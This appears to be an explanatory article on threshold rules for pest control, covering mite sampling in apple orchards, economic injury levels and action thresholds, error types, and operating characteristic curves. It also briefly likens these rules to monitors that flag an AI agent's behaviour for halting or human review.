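# Threshold rules for intervention when monitoring is noisy and diagnosis is imperfect

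## What a threshold rule is and how it can go wrong

Under a threshold rule, someone measures a quantity and intervenes if the measurement is past a set value. Farmers use such rules to decide when to spray a crop, and operators of AI systems use them to decide when to halt an automated agent. The measurement is nearly always imperfect, because it usually covers only part of what matters and whoever takes it can mistake one thing for another. As a result, people who follow a threshold rule sometimes intervene unnecessarily and sometimes fail to intervene when they should.

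Pest control has a long record of designing and testing these rules, mostly within integrated pest management, which relies first on natural enemies, resistant plants and cultivation methods, and holds pesticides in reserve. Binns and Nyrop (1992), in *Sampling Insect Populations for the Purpose of IPM Decision Making*, gave two reasons why this approach depends on decision rules. Growers often have to cut back broad-spectrum pesticides before biological control can work, so they need a way to tell when they can skip a spray. They also need to know when biological control has failed and they should intervene.

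### The four parts of a rule

European red mites pierce apple leaves and empty their cells until the foliage turns bronze. Suppose a grower whose block of apple trees has a history of these mites picks 25 leaves, counts the mites on them through a hand lens, and sprays if the mean is above five per leaf, or more than 125 mites in all. This rule simplifies the advice in Michigan State University's *Managing mites in apples*, which recommends sampling 25 leaves at each of three to five sites in a block and treating at five to seven mites per leaf through July.

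The first part of the rule is the true state, here the mean number of mites per leaf across all leaves in the block, which nobody sees. The action threshold is the level of the true state at which the grower should act. Pest researchers call it the economic threshold. It derives from the economic injury level, the lowest pest density at which the damage prevented pays for the treatment.

The grower does see the indicator, which is the mean on the 25 leaves. Indicators can be indirect measures of the thing of interest. Hughes, Reed and McRoberts (2020), in *Information Graphs Incorporating Predictive Values of Disease Forecasts*, note that decisions about plant disease often rest on a "proxy risk variable". Even in the orchard, few growers count every mite. In Michigan State University's method, they count infested leaves and read the mean off a chart. On that chart, 20 infested leaves out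 of 25 correspond to 4.7 red mites per leaf and 22 correspond to 11.4, so a difference of two infested leaves separates a block just under the treatment level from one far above it.

The third part is the cut-off, the value of the indicator at which the grower sprays. In the example, the cut-off and the action threshold are both five, but they need not match. A grower who fears mite damage more than the cost of a spray could spray at a sample mean of four while still believing that the action threshold is a density of five.

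Last comes the action itself, in this case an application of miticide.

A monitor, meaning a program or model that scores an AI agent's behaviour, fits the same scheme. The true state is whether the agent is doing something it should not, the indicator is the monitor's score, and a score past the cut-off is a flag. The action might be halting the agent or passing its work to a human reviewer.

### Above or below, not how many

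The grower only needs to know whether the mite density is above or below the action threshold, so the task is to classify the density, not to estimate it. Madden, Hughes and Van Den Bosch (2007), in *Decision Making in the Practice of Plant Disease Management*, stress that these are different tasks. They trace the most developed theory of sampling for classification to industrial quality control, where an inspector examines a few items to decide whether to accept a batch and does not need to know the exact share of defective ones.

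Classifying a pest population as above or below the threshold takes less sampling than estimating its density, because classification needs precision only near the threshold. Suppose the first five leaves hold 150 mites. The mean is 30, and although the true figure might well be 20 or 40, the grower would spray in either case and can stop counting. Someone who wanted to estimate the density to within a quarter of its value would have to continue. A University of Florida guide to sampling arthropods contrasts pest scouting with life-table studies, in which researchers follow deaths and arrivals from one life stage to the next and need precise figures for each. Binns and Nyrop ranked four kinds of sampling plan by cost, and found that sorting a population into two classes cost the least and estimating its density cost the most. The other two kinds were plans with three classes, which suit a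 grower who would like to look again in a few days when the density is middling, and plans that sample more heavily when the running mean is close to the threshold.

Sample size can be reduced least when the true density is close to the action threshold, because a small sample cannot then show whether the density is above or below it. Washington State University offers growers a simple method, which is to sample a fixed number of leaves from a fixed number of trees, enough to be accurate when the population is near the threshold. When the population is far from the threshold, a smaller sample would be enough.

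Classification also allows a cruder check of each leaf. Breth and Shaw (2016), in *Apple IPM for Beginners*, tell New York growers to take four leaves from each of 15 trees and to "count infested leaves, not mites". If fewer than 15 of the 60 leaves are infested, no action is necessary. The grower doesn't need to estimate the mean number of mites per leaf. Binns and Nyrop point out that checking for presence or absence is usually faster per leaf but makes the classification less certain.

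### The two errors

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the grower treats and whether the orchard needs treatment. The table below gives invented figures for each outcome in 200 orchards whose growers all follow the same rule.

| | Spraying needed | Spraying not needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grower sprays | 32 (correct) | 16 (false alarms) | 48 |
| Grower does not spray | 8 (misses) | 144 (correct) | 152 |
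| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

A false alarm leads to spraying an orchard that did not need it, and a miss means failing to spray one that did. According to Sterling's *Sample Sizes to Estimate Populations of Pest Species and Beneficials*, a false alarm wastes chemicals and labor, while a miss may reduce yield and profit. The plans Sterling describes use 80% confidence against both errors, which lets a scout decide in about 15 minutes per field. Higher confidence would have required longer sampling.

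Prevalence is the share of orchards that need spraying, here 40 of 200, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of those 40 that the growers spray, 32 of 40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other 160 that they leave alone, 144 of 160, or 90%. The probability that a given spray was justified is a separate measure, the predictive value. Here it is 32 of the 48 sprayed orchards, or about 67%, and it would fall if fewer orchards had mites.

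The USDA Agricultural Research Service advises treating sensitivity and specificity separately, as two kinds of accuracy. Combining them into one number, the share of correct decisions, can hide missed outbreaks. In the invented example, the rule is right in 176 of the 200 orchards, or 88%, while a policy of never spraying would be right in 80%. If only ten of the 200 orchards needed treatment, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the rule would be right about 90% of the time and never spraying would be right 95% of the time, even though a grower who never sprays misses every outbreak.

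Moving the cut-off reduces one type of error but increases the other. *The application of decision theory in pest and disease management* (2002) explains that a low cut-off reduces misses and a high one reduces false alarms. If the growers sprayed at four mites per leaf instead of five, they would catch some of the eight orchards they now miss, but also needlessly spray some of the 144 they now rightly leave alone.

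Real data for this table are hard to get because a grower who has sprayed never learns whether the mites would have done damage. Filling in the top row therefore requires plots deliberately left untreated.

### Three sources of error

A false alarm or a miss can have three causes. The 25 leaves may not have represented the block, the grower may have misidentified what was on them, or the action threshold may have been wrong. Picking more leaves helps only with the first problem, and not always then.

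#### An unrepresentative sample

Mites cluster, so a single leaf can distort the sample mean. Suppose the true mean in the block is three per leaf, so the grower should not spray. The grower picks 25 leaves. Of these, 24 carry two mites each, and the last comes from the middle of a small outbreak and carries 80. The total is 128, the mean is just over five, and the grower sprays. If the last leaf had been like the others, the mean would have been two. This kind of chance error is called sampling noise. It arises because the grower looks at only part of the block, and it shrinks as the number of leaves grows.

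A sample can also be misleading because of where the grower picked the leaves. According to Purdue University's *Mite Management in Apples*, most growers know where mites appear first, often in Red Delicious trees or along a gravel road, and should begin scouting there. That is sound advice for catching an outbreak early, but a grower who took all 25 leaves beside the gravel road would overstate the mean for the block, and another hundred leaves from the same row would not correct the error. Binns and Nyrop distinguish precision, which means small variance, from accuracy, which means lack of bias, and the roadside sample could be very precise but inaccurate.

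The usual remedy is to spread the sample out. Purdue University suggests taking four leaves from each of five trees, high and low, inside and outside the canopy. *Estimating Mite Populations in Southern Oregon Pear Orchards* supports sampling many trees rather than taking many leaves from a few. Five leaves from one limb gave an adequate picture of a tree, but densities differed greatly between trees, even of one variety. These methods are not random sampling in the statistical sense, although most of the theory assumes random sampling. A scout who walks a path through a field and stops when the answer seems clear violates that assumption, and how much harm this does depends on how the pests are distributed. Binns and Nyrop thought that in practice a representative sample may matter more than a random one.

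#### Misidentified mites

Some of the mites on an apple leaf are predators that eat the pest. UC IPM's *Natural Enemies of Pest Mites*, from the University of California's pest management programme, describes the western predatory mite as about the size of a twospotted spider mite, but without the spots and cream to amber red in colour. The British crop research organisation NIAB describes another predator as pale straw in colour, sometimes with a red gut after eating red spider mite. These differences are hard to see on a moving mite through a hand lens.

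Suppose the 25 leaves carry 120 pest mites and 12 predators. A correct count gives a mean of 4.8 pest mites per leaf, and the grower does not spray. If the grower mistakes the predators for pests, the mean rises to 5.28 and the grower sprays. This is diagnostic error, an error in classifying what one has looked at. Here it also hides a reason not to spray, since predators can make treatment unnecessary. UC IPM's *Webspinning Spider Mites*, which deals with a related group of pests, advises that one predator to ten pest mites may be enough. A larger sample would not correct the error, because ten times as many leaves, misread in the same way, would give the same 5.28.

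Diagnostic error can also lower the count, when the observer overlooks mites. *Monitoring mites in orchards* (2022), a study from Victoria, Australia, compared the industry's standard check of ten leaves per section of row under a hand lens with a laboratory check of two or four leaves per tree under a microscope. The microscope check detected more species and more infestation, especially early in an outbreak, and the two-leaf version took about as much effort as the hand lens check. The trial covered one pear orchard in one season.

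In other cases, the decision to act is right but a wrong diagnosis makes the action ineffective. Cesar Australia's *Blue oat mites in south-eastern Australia* reports that people often mistake these crop pests for the redlegged earth mite. Umina and Hoffmann (1999), in *Tolerance of cryptic species of blue oat mites*, found that one blue oat mite species was more tolerant than its relatives of all four pesticides tested, so a farmer who confuses the species may choose a spray that does not work.

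Little is known about how often growers misidentify pests. *The Future of Organic Insect Pest Management* found very few publications on the question, and cites a Missouri survey in which 84 growers rated their own ability at 3.14 out of 5 on average, but their accuracy was not checked. Lopez and Liburd (2023), in *Miticidal Tools for Management of Southern Red Mites Infesting Southern Highbush Blueberries*, surveyed 37 Florida growers and found that 38% felt very confident of identifying mite pests, though confidence is weak evidence of skill. *A real‐world implementation of a nationwide, long‐term monitoring program* has better figures, but for earthworms. Experts rechecked every earthworm that farmland observers had classified in one French region, and found 22% of 1,932 worms in the wrong group in 2013. The rate fell to 14% after the observers received an identification tool, and to 5%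 by 2016 after training sessions. These rates may not apply to mites, but they suggest that diagnostic error can be large and that training reduces it.

Automating the count does not eliminate the problem. The camera traps in *Remote monitoring of Cydia pomonella adults among an assemblage of nontargets* counted some moths of other species as codling moths, the target pest.

#### A wrong action threshold

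Even a perfect count can lead to the wrong decision if the grower compares it with the wrong threshold. Published thresholds for mites on apples vary widely. Michigan State University uses 5 to 7 mites per leaf through July and 10 to 15 in August, while Purdue University starts the season at 2.5. NIAB considers treatment justified at a mean of 2. NC State Extension recommends treatment at 5 to 10 where predators are too few, but at 1 or 2 where a leaf disease called Alternaria blotch is present.

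There are good reasons for much of this spread. NIAB includes eggs in its count, for instance, and leaves can tolerate more mites late in the season. Penn State Extension sets its thresholds by crop load and time of year, and notes that drought or damage from other pests lowers them. The right number depends on the orchard and the year, so a grower who copies a single figure from a leaflet may be far off. Suppose that in a dry summer the right threshold for the block is 2.5, but the grower is still using five. If the true density is four, the grower should spray. A sample of 25 leaves might by chance overestimate the density enough to prompt spraying, but a sample of 2,500 leaves will measure it almost exactly, and the grower will almost certainly not spray.

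Nyrop, Binns and van der Werf (1999), in *Sampling for IPM Decision Making*, concluded that this fault deserves the most attention. They found that altering the critical density often greatly changed how often a plan led to action at a given true density, while altering the sample size or the assumed scatter of the pests changed it little. Nyrop and Lakso, in *Modeling from a Crop Protection Decision Support Perspective*, illustrated the same point with European red mite and a leaf-mining moth. Nyrop co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent confirmations, and neither deals with misidentified pests. Still, the results cast doubt on how research budgets were divided, because entomologists had put considerable effort into describing how pests scatter over leaves and much less into finding out how many pests it takes to do damage worth preventing.

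## Choosing the level at which action pays

Pest researchers usually set an action threshold by working out the pest density at which treatment would just pay for itself, and then advising farmers to treat at a somewhat lower density. The method dates from 1959, when the Californian entomologists Vernon Stern, Ray Smith, Robert van den Bosch and Kenneth Hagen published a proposal for using insecticides alongside biological control.

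### The 1959 proposal

Farmers rapidly adopted DDT and other synthetic insecticides in the 1940s and 1950s, which soon caused new problems. Higley and Peterson (2008), in *Economic decision rules for IPM*, name two that prompted the proposal. Pests in California had become resistant to insecticides, and the insecticides were killing the pests' natural enemies. Pests that survived a spray, or moved in from neighbouring fields, could then multiply unchecked, and the farmer had to spray again. Spraying could also bring back a pest that had been under control. Two imported natural enemies had kept the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect, at harmless levels on California citrus since 1888. When growers in the San Joaquin Valley began using DDT, it wiped out one of them, a ladybird, and the scale became a major pest again.

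Stern and his colleagues wanted farmers to spray only when the damage prevented would justify the cost, so they had to define how many pests were too many. *Economic Injury Levels in Theory and Practice* (Pedigo, Hutchins and Higley, 1986) traces the question to a 1934 paper by W. D. Pierce, who asked at what point insect attack becomes damage worth controlling. In 1959, Stern and his colleagues defined economic damage as the amount of injury that justifies the cost of control. The economic injury level is the lowest pest density that causes this much damage. The economic threshold, or action threshold, is the density at which to start control so that a growing population doesn't reach the injury level.

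Suppose a spray costs $30 a hectare. Economic damage is then enough injury to the crop that spraying would save $30 of yield per hectare. The injury level is the number of larvae per plant that would cause this damage, and the action threshold is the lower number at which the farmer should arrange the spray.

The last two terms are easy to confuse. In a talk covered in JCS Marketing's *Economic Thresholds Are Cornerstones of Integrated Pest Management* (2025), the plant pathologist Neil McRoberts stressed that the injury level is a number of pests, not a sum of money, and that the farmer has to act before the population reaches it. Pedigo and colleagues complained that many researchers had published injury levels as economic thresholds. A farmer who uses such a figure as a threshold will usually treat too late.

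### The break-even formula

The 1959 definitions did not include a formula. The first was published 13 years later, according to Peterson and Hunt (2003) in *The Probabilistic Economic Injury Level*. Most researchers now use a version derived by balancing what a treatment costs against what it saves.

Take a crop with N larvae per plant. Each larva per plant causes an amount of injury I, such as the percentage of leaf area it eats. Each unit of injury reduces the yield by D tonnes per hectare. Without treatment, the farmer therefore loses N × I × D tonnes per hectare. Treatment prevents only a proportion K of this loss, because some of the larvae survive. If the crop sells for V dollars a tonne, the treatment saves V × N × I × D × K dollars per hectare, and it costs C dollars per hectare. It breaks even when

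V × N × I × D × K = C

and solving for N gives the economic injury level:

N = C / (V × I × D × K)

Suppose spraying costs $30 a hectare and the crop sells for $200 a tonne. Each larva per plant eats 5% of the leaf area, and each 1% of leaf area lost reduces the yield by 0.01 tonnes per hectare, so I × D is 0.05 tonnes per hectare. The spray prevents 80% of the loss. The injury level is 30 / (200 × 0.05 × 0.8), or 3.75 larvae per plant. At that density, untreated larvae would destroy $37.50 worth of crop per hectare, and the spray would save $30 of this, which equals its cost.

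If the price of the crop halves to $100 a tonne, the injury level doubles to 7.5. Each larva eats as much as before, but what it eats is worth half as much, so it takes twice as many larvae to justify the spray.

A less effective spray also raises the injury level. If it prevented only 40% of the loss, the level would again be 7.5, because the farmer would pay the same $30 for half the protection. Many researchers leave K out, thereby assuming that the treatment is fully effective. In the example, this would lower the injury level to 3. Pedigo and colleagues defended the practice, arguing that a treatment worth recommending usually leaves too few pests to cause appreciable loss. They kept K for cases where the survivors still do damage.

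The other terms vary in how hard they are to estimate. The farmer knows the cost of treatment (pesticide, machinery and labour) when deciding whether to spray. The price is a forecast, since the farmer may have to spray weeks before harvest. The injury per pest comes from experiments that measure how much an insect eats. The hardest term to estimate is D, the yield lost per unit of injury. Researchers estimate it by comparing plots with different numbers of pests or by removing leaves to simulate injury. Seiter (2018), in *Integrated Pest Management*, points out that they often skip measuring injury per pest and D separately and instead relate yield directly to pest density.

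D also varies from year to year. Pedigo and colleagues cite two studies of the green cloverworm, a caterpillar that eats soybean leaves. Both used the same location and methods, but in different growing conditions, and one found half as much yield loss per insect as the other. Using the lower figure would have doubled the injury level, just as halving the price would.

### Acting before the injury level

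A farmer who finds 3.75 larvae per plant and decides to spray still has to arrange the spraying. Pedigo and colleagues divide the delay into the time needed to decide, to carry out the treatment, and for the treatment to take effect. The pests multiply in the meantime, so the farmer has to start early enough for the treatment to work by the time they reach the injury level.

If a population grows continuously at a rate r per day and the total delay is t days, its density increases by a factor of e^(rt), where e is about 2.718. The action threshold is therefore the injury level divided by that factor:

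action threshold = injury level × e^(−rt)

With growth of 10% a day and a delay of five days, the factor e^(−0.5) is about 0.61, so 3.75 larvae per plant becomes about 2.3. The table shows how the two levels change when one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | Injury level (larvae per plant) | Action threshold (larvae per plant) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 2.3 |
| Crop price falls to $100 a tonne | 7.5 | 4.5 |
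| Pests grow by 15% a day | 3.75 | 1.8 |
| Delay lasts ten days | 3.75 | 1.4 |

The threshold also depends on how often the farmer checks the field. With weekly visits, the larvae could pass the threshold just after one visit and grow for another seven days before the next. To be sure they stay below 3.75, the farmer would need a threshold of about 1.1.

Researchers based the soybean aphid threshold on measured growth. Seiter reports an injury level of 674 aphids per plant and a threshold of 273, which advisers round down to 250. The threshold is meant to give farmers about a week to act before aphids reach the injury level, which implies growth of about 13% a day. Nobody can do this calculation for pests that move in and out of fields unpredictably, so advisers commonly set the threshold at 75% of the injury level, according to Seiter. At 10% growth a day, that leaves just under three days.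 This may be enough for a farmer who owns a sprayer, but probably not for one who has to book a contractor.

Acting early can lead to unnecessary spraying, because the threshold is based on a prediction that the population will keep growing. If bad weather or natural enemies stop that growth, the farmer has sprayed for nothing. The longer the delay before a control takes effect, the lower the threshold and the more often this will happen. Pedigo and colleagues concluded that fast controls, usually insecticides, are probably the least risky. This is awkward for a method meant to protect natural enemies, since releasing predators takes longer to work than spraying.

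The age of the pests complicates the forecast further. A green cloverworm does about three-quarters of its lifetime eating in its sixth and last larval stage. In one example from Pedigo and colleagues, a sample holds 12 second-stage, 6 fourth-stage and 2 sixth-stage larvae. Together these 20 larvae have eaten about as much as 2.9 larvae would in a lifetime, but if all of them survived, they would eventually eat as much as 20. The right response depends on how many will die before they finish feeding, which a simple count of larvae doesn't show.

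### When loss is not proportional to pest numbers

In the formula, D is a single number, so doubling the number of larvae always doubles the yield loss. Crops often lose less yield than this implies. Pedigo and colleagues describe a general damage curve, which plots yield against injury, and name its parts.

At low levels of injury, many plants show tolerance: they yield as much as uninjured plants. Some overcompensate and yield more. As injury increases, plants enter a compensation phase, in which they make up for some of the injury but each further unit reduces yield by more than the last. Loss then becomes linear, with each unit reducing yield by the same amount. Under very heavy injury the curve levels off because there is little yield left to lose. Few crops go through all of these phases. A pest that feeds on the harvested fruit tends to cause linear loss from the start, while plants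 have more scope to compensate for lost leaves.

Tolerance raises the injury level. Suppose the crop in the example can support two larvae per plant without loss, and loses 0.05 tonnes per hectare for each further larva. The spray has to save 0.15 tonnes, worth $30, to pay for itself. Three larvae beyond the first two would destroy that much, so the injury level rises from 3.75 to five. The spray would leave one larva per plant alive, but the crop can tolerate it, so K no longer affects the injury level.

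Compensation has a similar but more gradual effect. Since D is smaller at low densities, a researcher who measures it in heavily infested plots and applies it to light infestations will set the injury level too low, and farmers will spray unnecessarily. Where a crop overcompensates, D is negative, and spraying costs money and reduces the yield.

Levelling off leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose that the first four larvae on each plant reduce yield by 0.05 tonnes per hectare each and any more do no further damage. An experiment with ten larvae per plant would show a total loss of 0.2 tonnes, or 0.02 per larva, and the formula would give an injury level of 9.4. Spraying actually pays only between 3.75 and five larvae per plant, because above five the survivors of an 80% kill would still do much of the damage. At ten larvae per plant, the spray would leave two alive and save only 0.1 tonnes,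 worth $20. A rule to spray above a certain density would therefore be wrong for such a pest. Pedigo and colleagues thought the part of the curve where damage levels off rarely matters, because the injury level is usually far below it, but they noted that researchers usually describe aphid damage with this part alone.

A straight line often describes the relationship between pest density and yield loss well enough in practice. Riley argues in *Economic Injury Level (EIL) and Economic Threshold (ET) Concepts in Pest Management* that the curve only needs to be roughly straight over the range of densities where the decision is in doubt, but researchers have to test low densities to find out whether it is.

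### Objections to the method

#### Many thresholds are educated guesses

The formula needs several seasons of field experiments for each pest and crop, and for many pests nobody has done them. Seiter explains that some insects appear too sporadically for researchers to measure their effect on yield, so advisers estimate a threshold from experience. Riley calls these estimates nominal thresholds and says they account for a significant number of the thresholds in use. Because nobody knows why they work, nobody can tell how to adjust them when farmers change varieties or planting dates.

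Riley replies that a guess can still be a useful starting point, and that advisers can improve it by raising or lowering the threshold after each season according to the yield. This is reasonable, but farmers will notice when they hold off and lose part of the crop, and won't notice when they spray unnecessarily. Thresholds adjusted this way would therefore tend to drift too low.

#### The inputs are uncertain

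Even a calculated injury level depends on averages. Peterson and Hunt examined how much this matters for the alfalfa weevil, whose larvae eat alfalfa leaves. They fixed the cost of treatment at $24.71 a hectare and gave each of the other terms a range of values, some more likely than others. A computer then calculated the injury level 10,000 times, each time drawing new random values for the other terms. They called the result a probabilistic economic injury level.

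The median was 4.9 larvae per stem, almost exactly what the formula gives with average values. Half of the results fell between 4.1 and 6.1, and 90% fell between 3.2 and 8.8, nearly a threefold range. Peterson and Hunt suggest that growers choose from this range according to how much risk they will accept. Someone selling premium hay for horses might use 4.1, which leaves a 25% chance that the true injury level is lower. Someone growing feed for their own livestock might accept a higher figure.

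The yield lost per unit of injury accounted for 72% of the variance, and the price of hay for only 5%. Peterson and Hunt concluded that research should concentrate on yield loss. But the price range came from a single year, and a longer record would probably have given price a larger share. They also acknowledge that their figure for yield loss came from one field study over two seasons, so its spread combines real differences between fields with experimental error. A grower who picks 4.1 to be safe may partly be guarding against the imprecision of that study.

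#### The formula leaves out some costs

C is what the farmer pays, and spraying can also harm wildlife, water and people who never see the bill. Higley and Wintersteen (1992), in *A novel approach to environmental risk assessment of pesticides*, proposed adding these harms to the cost of treatment. They rated the environmental risks of individual insecticides, and surveyed field crop producers in four north central US states to put a monetary value on avoiding them. The formula becomes

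N = (C + E) / (V × I × D × K)

where E is the environmental cost per hectare. If E is $15 in the earlier example, the injury level rises from 3.75 to about 5.6.

Higley and Wintersteen concluded that such levels could reduce pesticide use dramatically and, because E differs between products, would also encourage farmers to choose less harmful ones. But the farmer bears the loss. At five larvae per plant, spraying would save $40 of crop for $30, so a farmer who follows the environmental level loses $10 a hectare, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Riley expects any estimate of E to be highly subjective, but leaving E out amounts to setting it at zero, which is hard to defend.

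The threshold also leaves out the cost of counting pests. In *When Pest Control Loses Its Target*, a 2026 paper on the soybean aphid in the US Midwest, Lee and Hennessy found that spraying responded only weakly to actual pest pressure. They argue that farmers may accept threshold rules in principle but have too little to gain from collecting the information the rules require.

#### Some pests have no tolerable density

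A few insects that carry a disease can do more harm than thousands that only feed. Seiter cites mosquitoes that spread malaria, for which no level of infection is acceptable. Pedigo and colleagues add that for many disease carriers, harm has no measurable relationship to the number of insects, and that nobody can put a market value on human life. They considered injury levels unworkable for most medical pests.

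For crops, the formula still works in principle but may be of little use. If one larva per plant reduced yield by five tonnes per hectare instead of 0.05, the injury level in the example would fall to 0.0375 larvae per plant, or about one larva for every 27 plants. The disease might already have spread by the time a scout found one. In that case, treating at or before the first sighting makes more sense than counting larvae.

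Stejskal (2003), in *‘Economic Injury Level’ and preventive pest control*, argues that preventive treatment needs an economic justification too, and that researchers can provide one by calculating an injury level that includes the costs of both preventive and responsive control. Some disease carriers may also have a tolerable density. One example is the Asian citrus psyllid, which spreads citrus greening, a disease that has devastated orchards in Florida. Chen, Stockton and colleagues (2022), in *Comparisons of economic thresholds for Asian citrus psyllid management*, compared several thresholds and concluded that a revised approach could reduce costs and improve yield. In an orchard where most trees already have the disease, keeping out every psyllid no longer protects much, so the usual comparison of costs and savings applies again.

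### New numbers for old thresholds

McRoberts said in his 2025 talk that the basics have not changed since 1959, but a recent review, described in Devdiscourse's *Rising temperatures and market shocks are rewriting economics of crop protection*, argues that the traditional formulas are no longer sufficient in a warming climate with volatile markets. The case is stronger against fixed thresholds than against the formula, which already includes the price. The calculation of the action threshold can also account for faster pest growth in warm weather, as in the third row of the table above.

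*Damage patterns and growth stage-specific economic thresholds* (2026) provides this kind of recalculation for the sesame leaf roller, a caterpillar. One larva per plant reduced yield by 55% on juvenile plants, 28% on plants that had not yet begun to flower, and 17% in early bloom. At expected prices, the injury level was therefore one larva per 28 juvenile plants but one per nine plants in early bloom, so a single threshold for the whole season would be badly wrong for one of these stages. The study also gives figures for other prices, yields and spray costs. If sesame rises from $1,700 to $2,200 a tonne, the injury level for juvenile plants falls to one larva per 36. However, the thresholds are set at a flat 75% of the injury levels, so the timing of intervention still depends on a rule of thumb.

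Other recent studies give figures for particular varieties and regions. *Estimation of the Economic Threshold for the Fall Army Worm Spodoptera frugiperda* (2025) found that a short variety of maize in northern Sinaloa, Mexico, lost about 32.5 kg of yield per hectare for each additional 1% of damage, and that control became worthwhile once 12% of plants were damaged. The study calls this an economic threshold, but it is an injury level by the 1959 definitions, so a farmer who needs time to arrange a spray should act earlier. Abdelmaksoud, El-Refai and colleagues (2026) did similar work on spider mites in Egyptian strawberries in *Estimation of economic injury levels and action thresholds*. Their field data come from 2019 and 2020, so growers would need to check the result against current prices.

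Delayed spraying may have reduced yields in a watermelon trial. *Insecticides outweigh rye cover crop in triggering secondary pest outbreaks* (2025) compared a standard spray programme with spraying only when cucumber beetles reached a threshold. Yields were similar in 2024, but in 2023 the threshold plots produced fewer and smaller melons. Beetle numbers in those plots had twice reached almost 11 per plant, and on one of those occasions the spray was late. Earlier work had found no loss at up to nine beetles per plant. The researchers suggest that a threshold of two per plant would leave more room for delays. They also say that spider mites may have contributed to the loss and that the beetles may have kept bees from the flowers, so the trial can't show how much of the loss an earlier spray would have prevented.

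## How sampling noise misleads a rule

A grower who knows the right action threshold still checks only 25 of the many thousands of leaves in the block, so chance can lead to the wrong decision. How often it does depends on how evenly the mites are spread across the leaves, and pests are rarely spread evenly across plants.

### Why pests cluster

A female mite lays her eggs where she feeds, and many of her offspring stay on the same leaf or move to one nearby. Some plants, and some parts of a plant, also suit a pest better than others. In *Risk Assessment for Tomato Fruitworm in Processing Tomato Crop*, Figueiredo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2020) found that fruitworm moths in Portugal laid mainly on exposed upper leaves just below open flowers. These moths lay eggs singly, but the eggs were still clumped across the field, though less so at low densities.

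Clumping matters most in small samples. In *Sampling*, Jones, Brunner and Warner (1993) describe a typical case where most leaves have few or no mites and the rest have many. If the true mean is three mites per leaf, a sample of three leaves could give a mean anywhere from zero to nine.

### Measuring the clumping

The simplest model of pest counts assumes no clumping, so each mite settles independently and is equally likely to land on any leaf. The number of mites per leaf then follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. If the mean is four mites per leaf, fewer than one leaf in 100 carries ten or more.

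The negative binomial distribution allows for clumping. It has a second parameter, k, and for a mean of m its variance is

variance = m + m²/k

A small k means strong clumping. As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the distribution approaches the Poisson. With a mean of four mites per leaf and a k of 0.85, the variance is about 23. Nearly a quarter of the leaves have no mites and half have two or fewer, while the 11% with ten or more carry about 40% of all the mites.

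One value of k rarely suits a species at every density. The British ecologist Taylor (1961), in *Aggregation, Variance and the Mean*, proposed a relationship that copes with this, now known as Taylor's power law:

variance = a × mean^b

On logarithmic scales this is a straight line, so researchers can estimate a and b by sampling many fields and plotting the variance of each sample against its mean. Figueiredo and colleagues explain that a depends on the habitat and the sampling method, while b measures how strongly the pest clumps. If a and b are both one, the variance equals the mean, as in the Poisson distribution. Biologists have since found the same power law in thousands of species.

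Taylor's law gives the variance at each density but not the full distribution, so researchers often combine it with the negative binomial. Binns and Nyrop give the conversion, k = m²/(am^b − m). They warn that values of a and b estimated in one place may not apply elsewhere, and that b may depend on pesticide use. *Dispersion statistics and sample size estimates for monitoring mite populations*, a study of South African apple orchards, found that Taylor's law described the counts better than a rival formula. However, spraying sometimes changed the values of a and b, and the variances differed between farms and seasons.

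### A worked example

For mites in Quebec apple orchards, Binns and Nyrop use a = 3.33 and b = 1.39. From these values, we can calculate how often a grower will make a mistake if they sample 25 leaves and spray when the mean is above five mites per leaf.

Suppose the true mean is four mites per leaf, so the grower should not spray. The variance between leaves is 3.33 × 4^1.39, or about 22.9. The mean of 25 independently chosen leaves has a variance of 22.9 / 25, or about 0.91, and a standard deviation of 0.96 mites per leaf. The cut-off is one mite above the true mean, which is 1.05 standard deviations. If the sample mean follows a normal distribution, it will exceed the cut-off about 15% of the time, causing the grower to spray unnecessarily.

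If the true mean is seven, the variance between leaves rises to 49.8 and the standard deviation of the sample mean rises to 1.41. The cut-off is then two mites, or 1.42 standard deviations, below the true mean, so the grower will fail to spray about 8% of the time.

If the counts were Poisson, the standard deviation at a true mean of four would be only 0.4, and the cut-off would be 2.5 standard deviations away. Someone who ignored clumping would therefore expect an unnecessary spray in about one in 160 such orchards, when the real figure is about one in seven.

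A sample is also more likely to miss a real outbreak than to suggest a false one. True means of three and seven are equally far from the cut-off, but the grower makes a mistake only 0.5% of the time at three and 8% of the time at seven, because counts vary more in heavier infestations.

The normal distribution is an approximation here, because clumped counts are skewed, with most leaves below the mean and a few far above it. Averaging over many leaves removes most of the skew. Nyrop and Simmons (1984), in *Errors Incurred When Using Iwao's Sequential Decision Rule in Insect Sampling*, suggest that about 20 sample units are often enough. In this example, using the negative binomial directly gives about 14% instead of 15%, and 7% instead of 8%.

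### The operating characteristic curve

Repeating the calculation at other densities gives the operating characteristic curve, which shows the probability that the grower decides not to spray at each true density. The table gives points on the curve for the 25-leaf rule and for two variations.

| True mean (mites per leaf) | 25 leaves | 100 leaves | 25 leaves, if counts were Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
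| 3 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 4 | 85% | 98% | 99% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| 7 | 8% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 8 | 3% | under 1% | under 1% |

The grower should not spray below the action threshold of five, so the probability of a false alarm there is 100% minus the figure in the table. Above five, the figure is the probability of a miss.

Ideally, the grower would never spray below five and always spray above it, so the curve would be a step, staying at 100% up to the threshold and then dropping straight to zero. Only a perfect count of the whole block could produce this curve. With a sample, the curve slopes down through the threshold, and the more the sample mean varies, the gentler the slope.

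The curve passes near one half at the threshold because the sample mean is then about as likely to fall above the cut-off as below it. A larger sample doesn't change this. The value is not exactly one half when the counts are skewed. In the mite example, the negative binomial gives about 53%, because a few heavily infested leaves raise the true mean and most samples slightly under-represent them.

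A larger sample makes the curve steeper, but the standard deviation of the sample mean falls only with the square root of the number of leaves, so halving it takes four times as many. With 25 leaves, the grower makes the wrong decision more than 10% of the time when the true mean is between about 3.8 and 6.8. With 100 leaves, this range narrows to between about 4.4 and 5.8.

Moving the cut-off shifts the curve sideways. If the grower sprayed at a sample mean of four instead of five, the chance of a miss at a true mean of seven would fall from 8% to 2%. But the chance of a false alarm at a true mean of three would rise from under 1% to 10%, and at a true mean of four it would be 50%.

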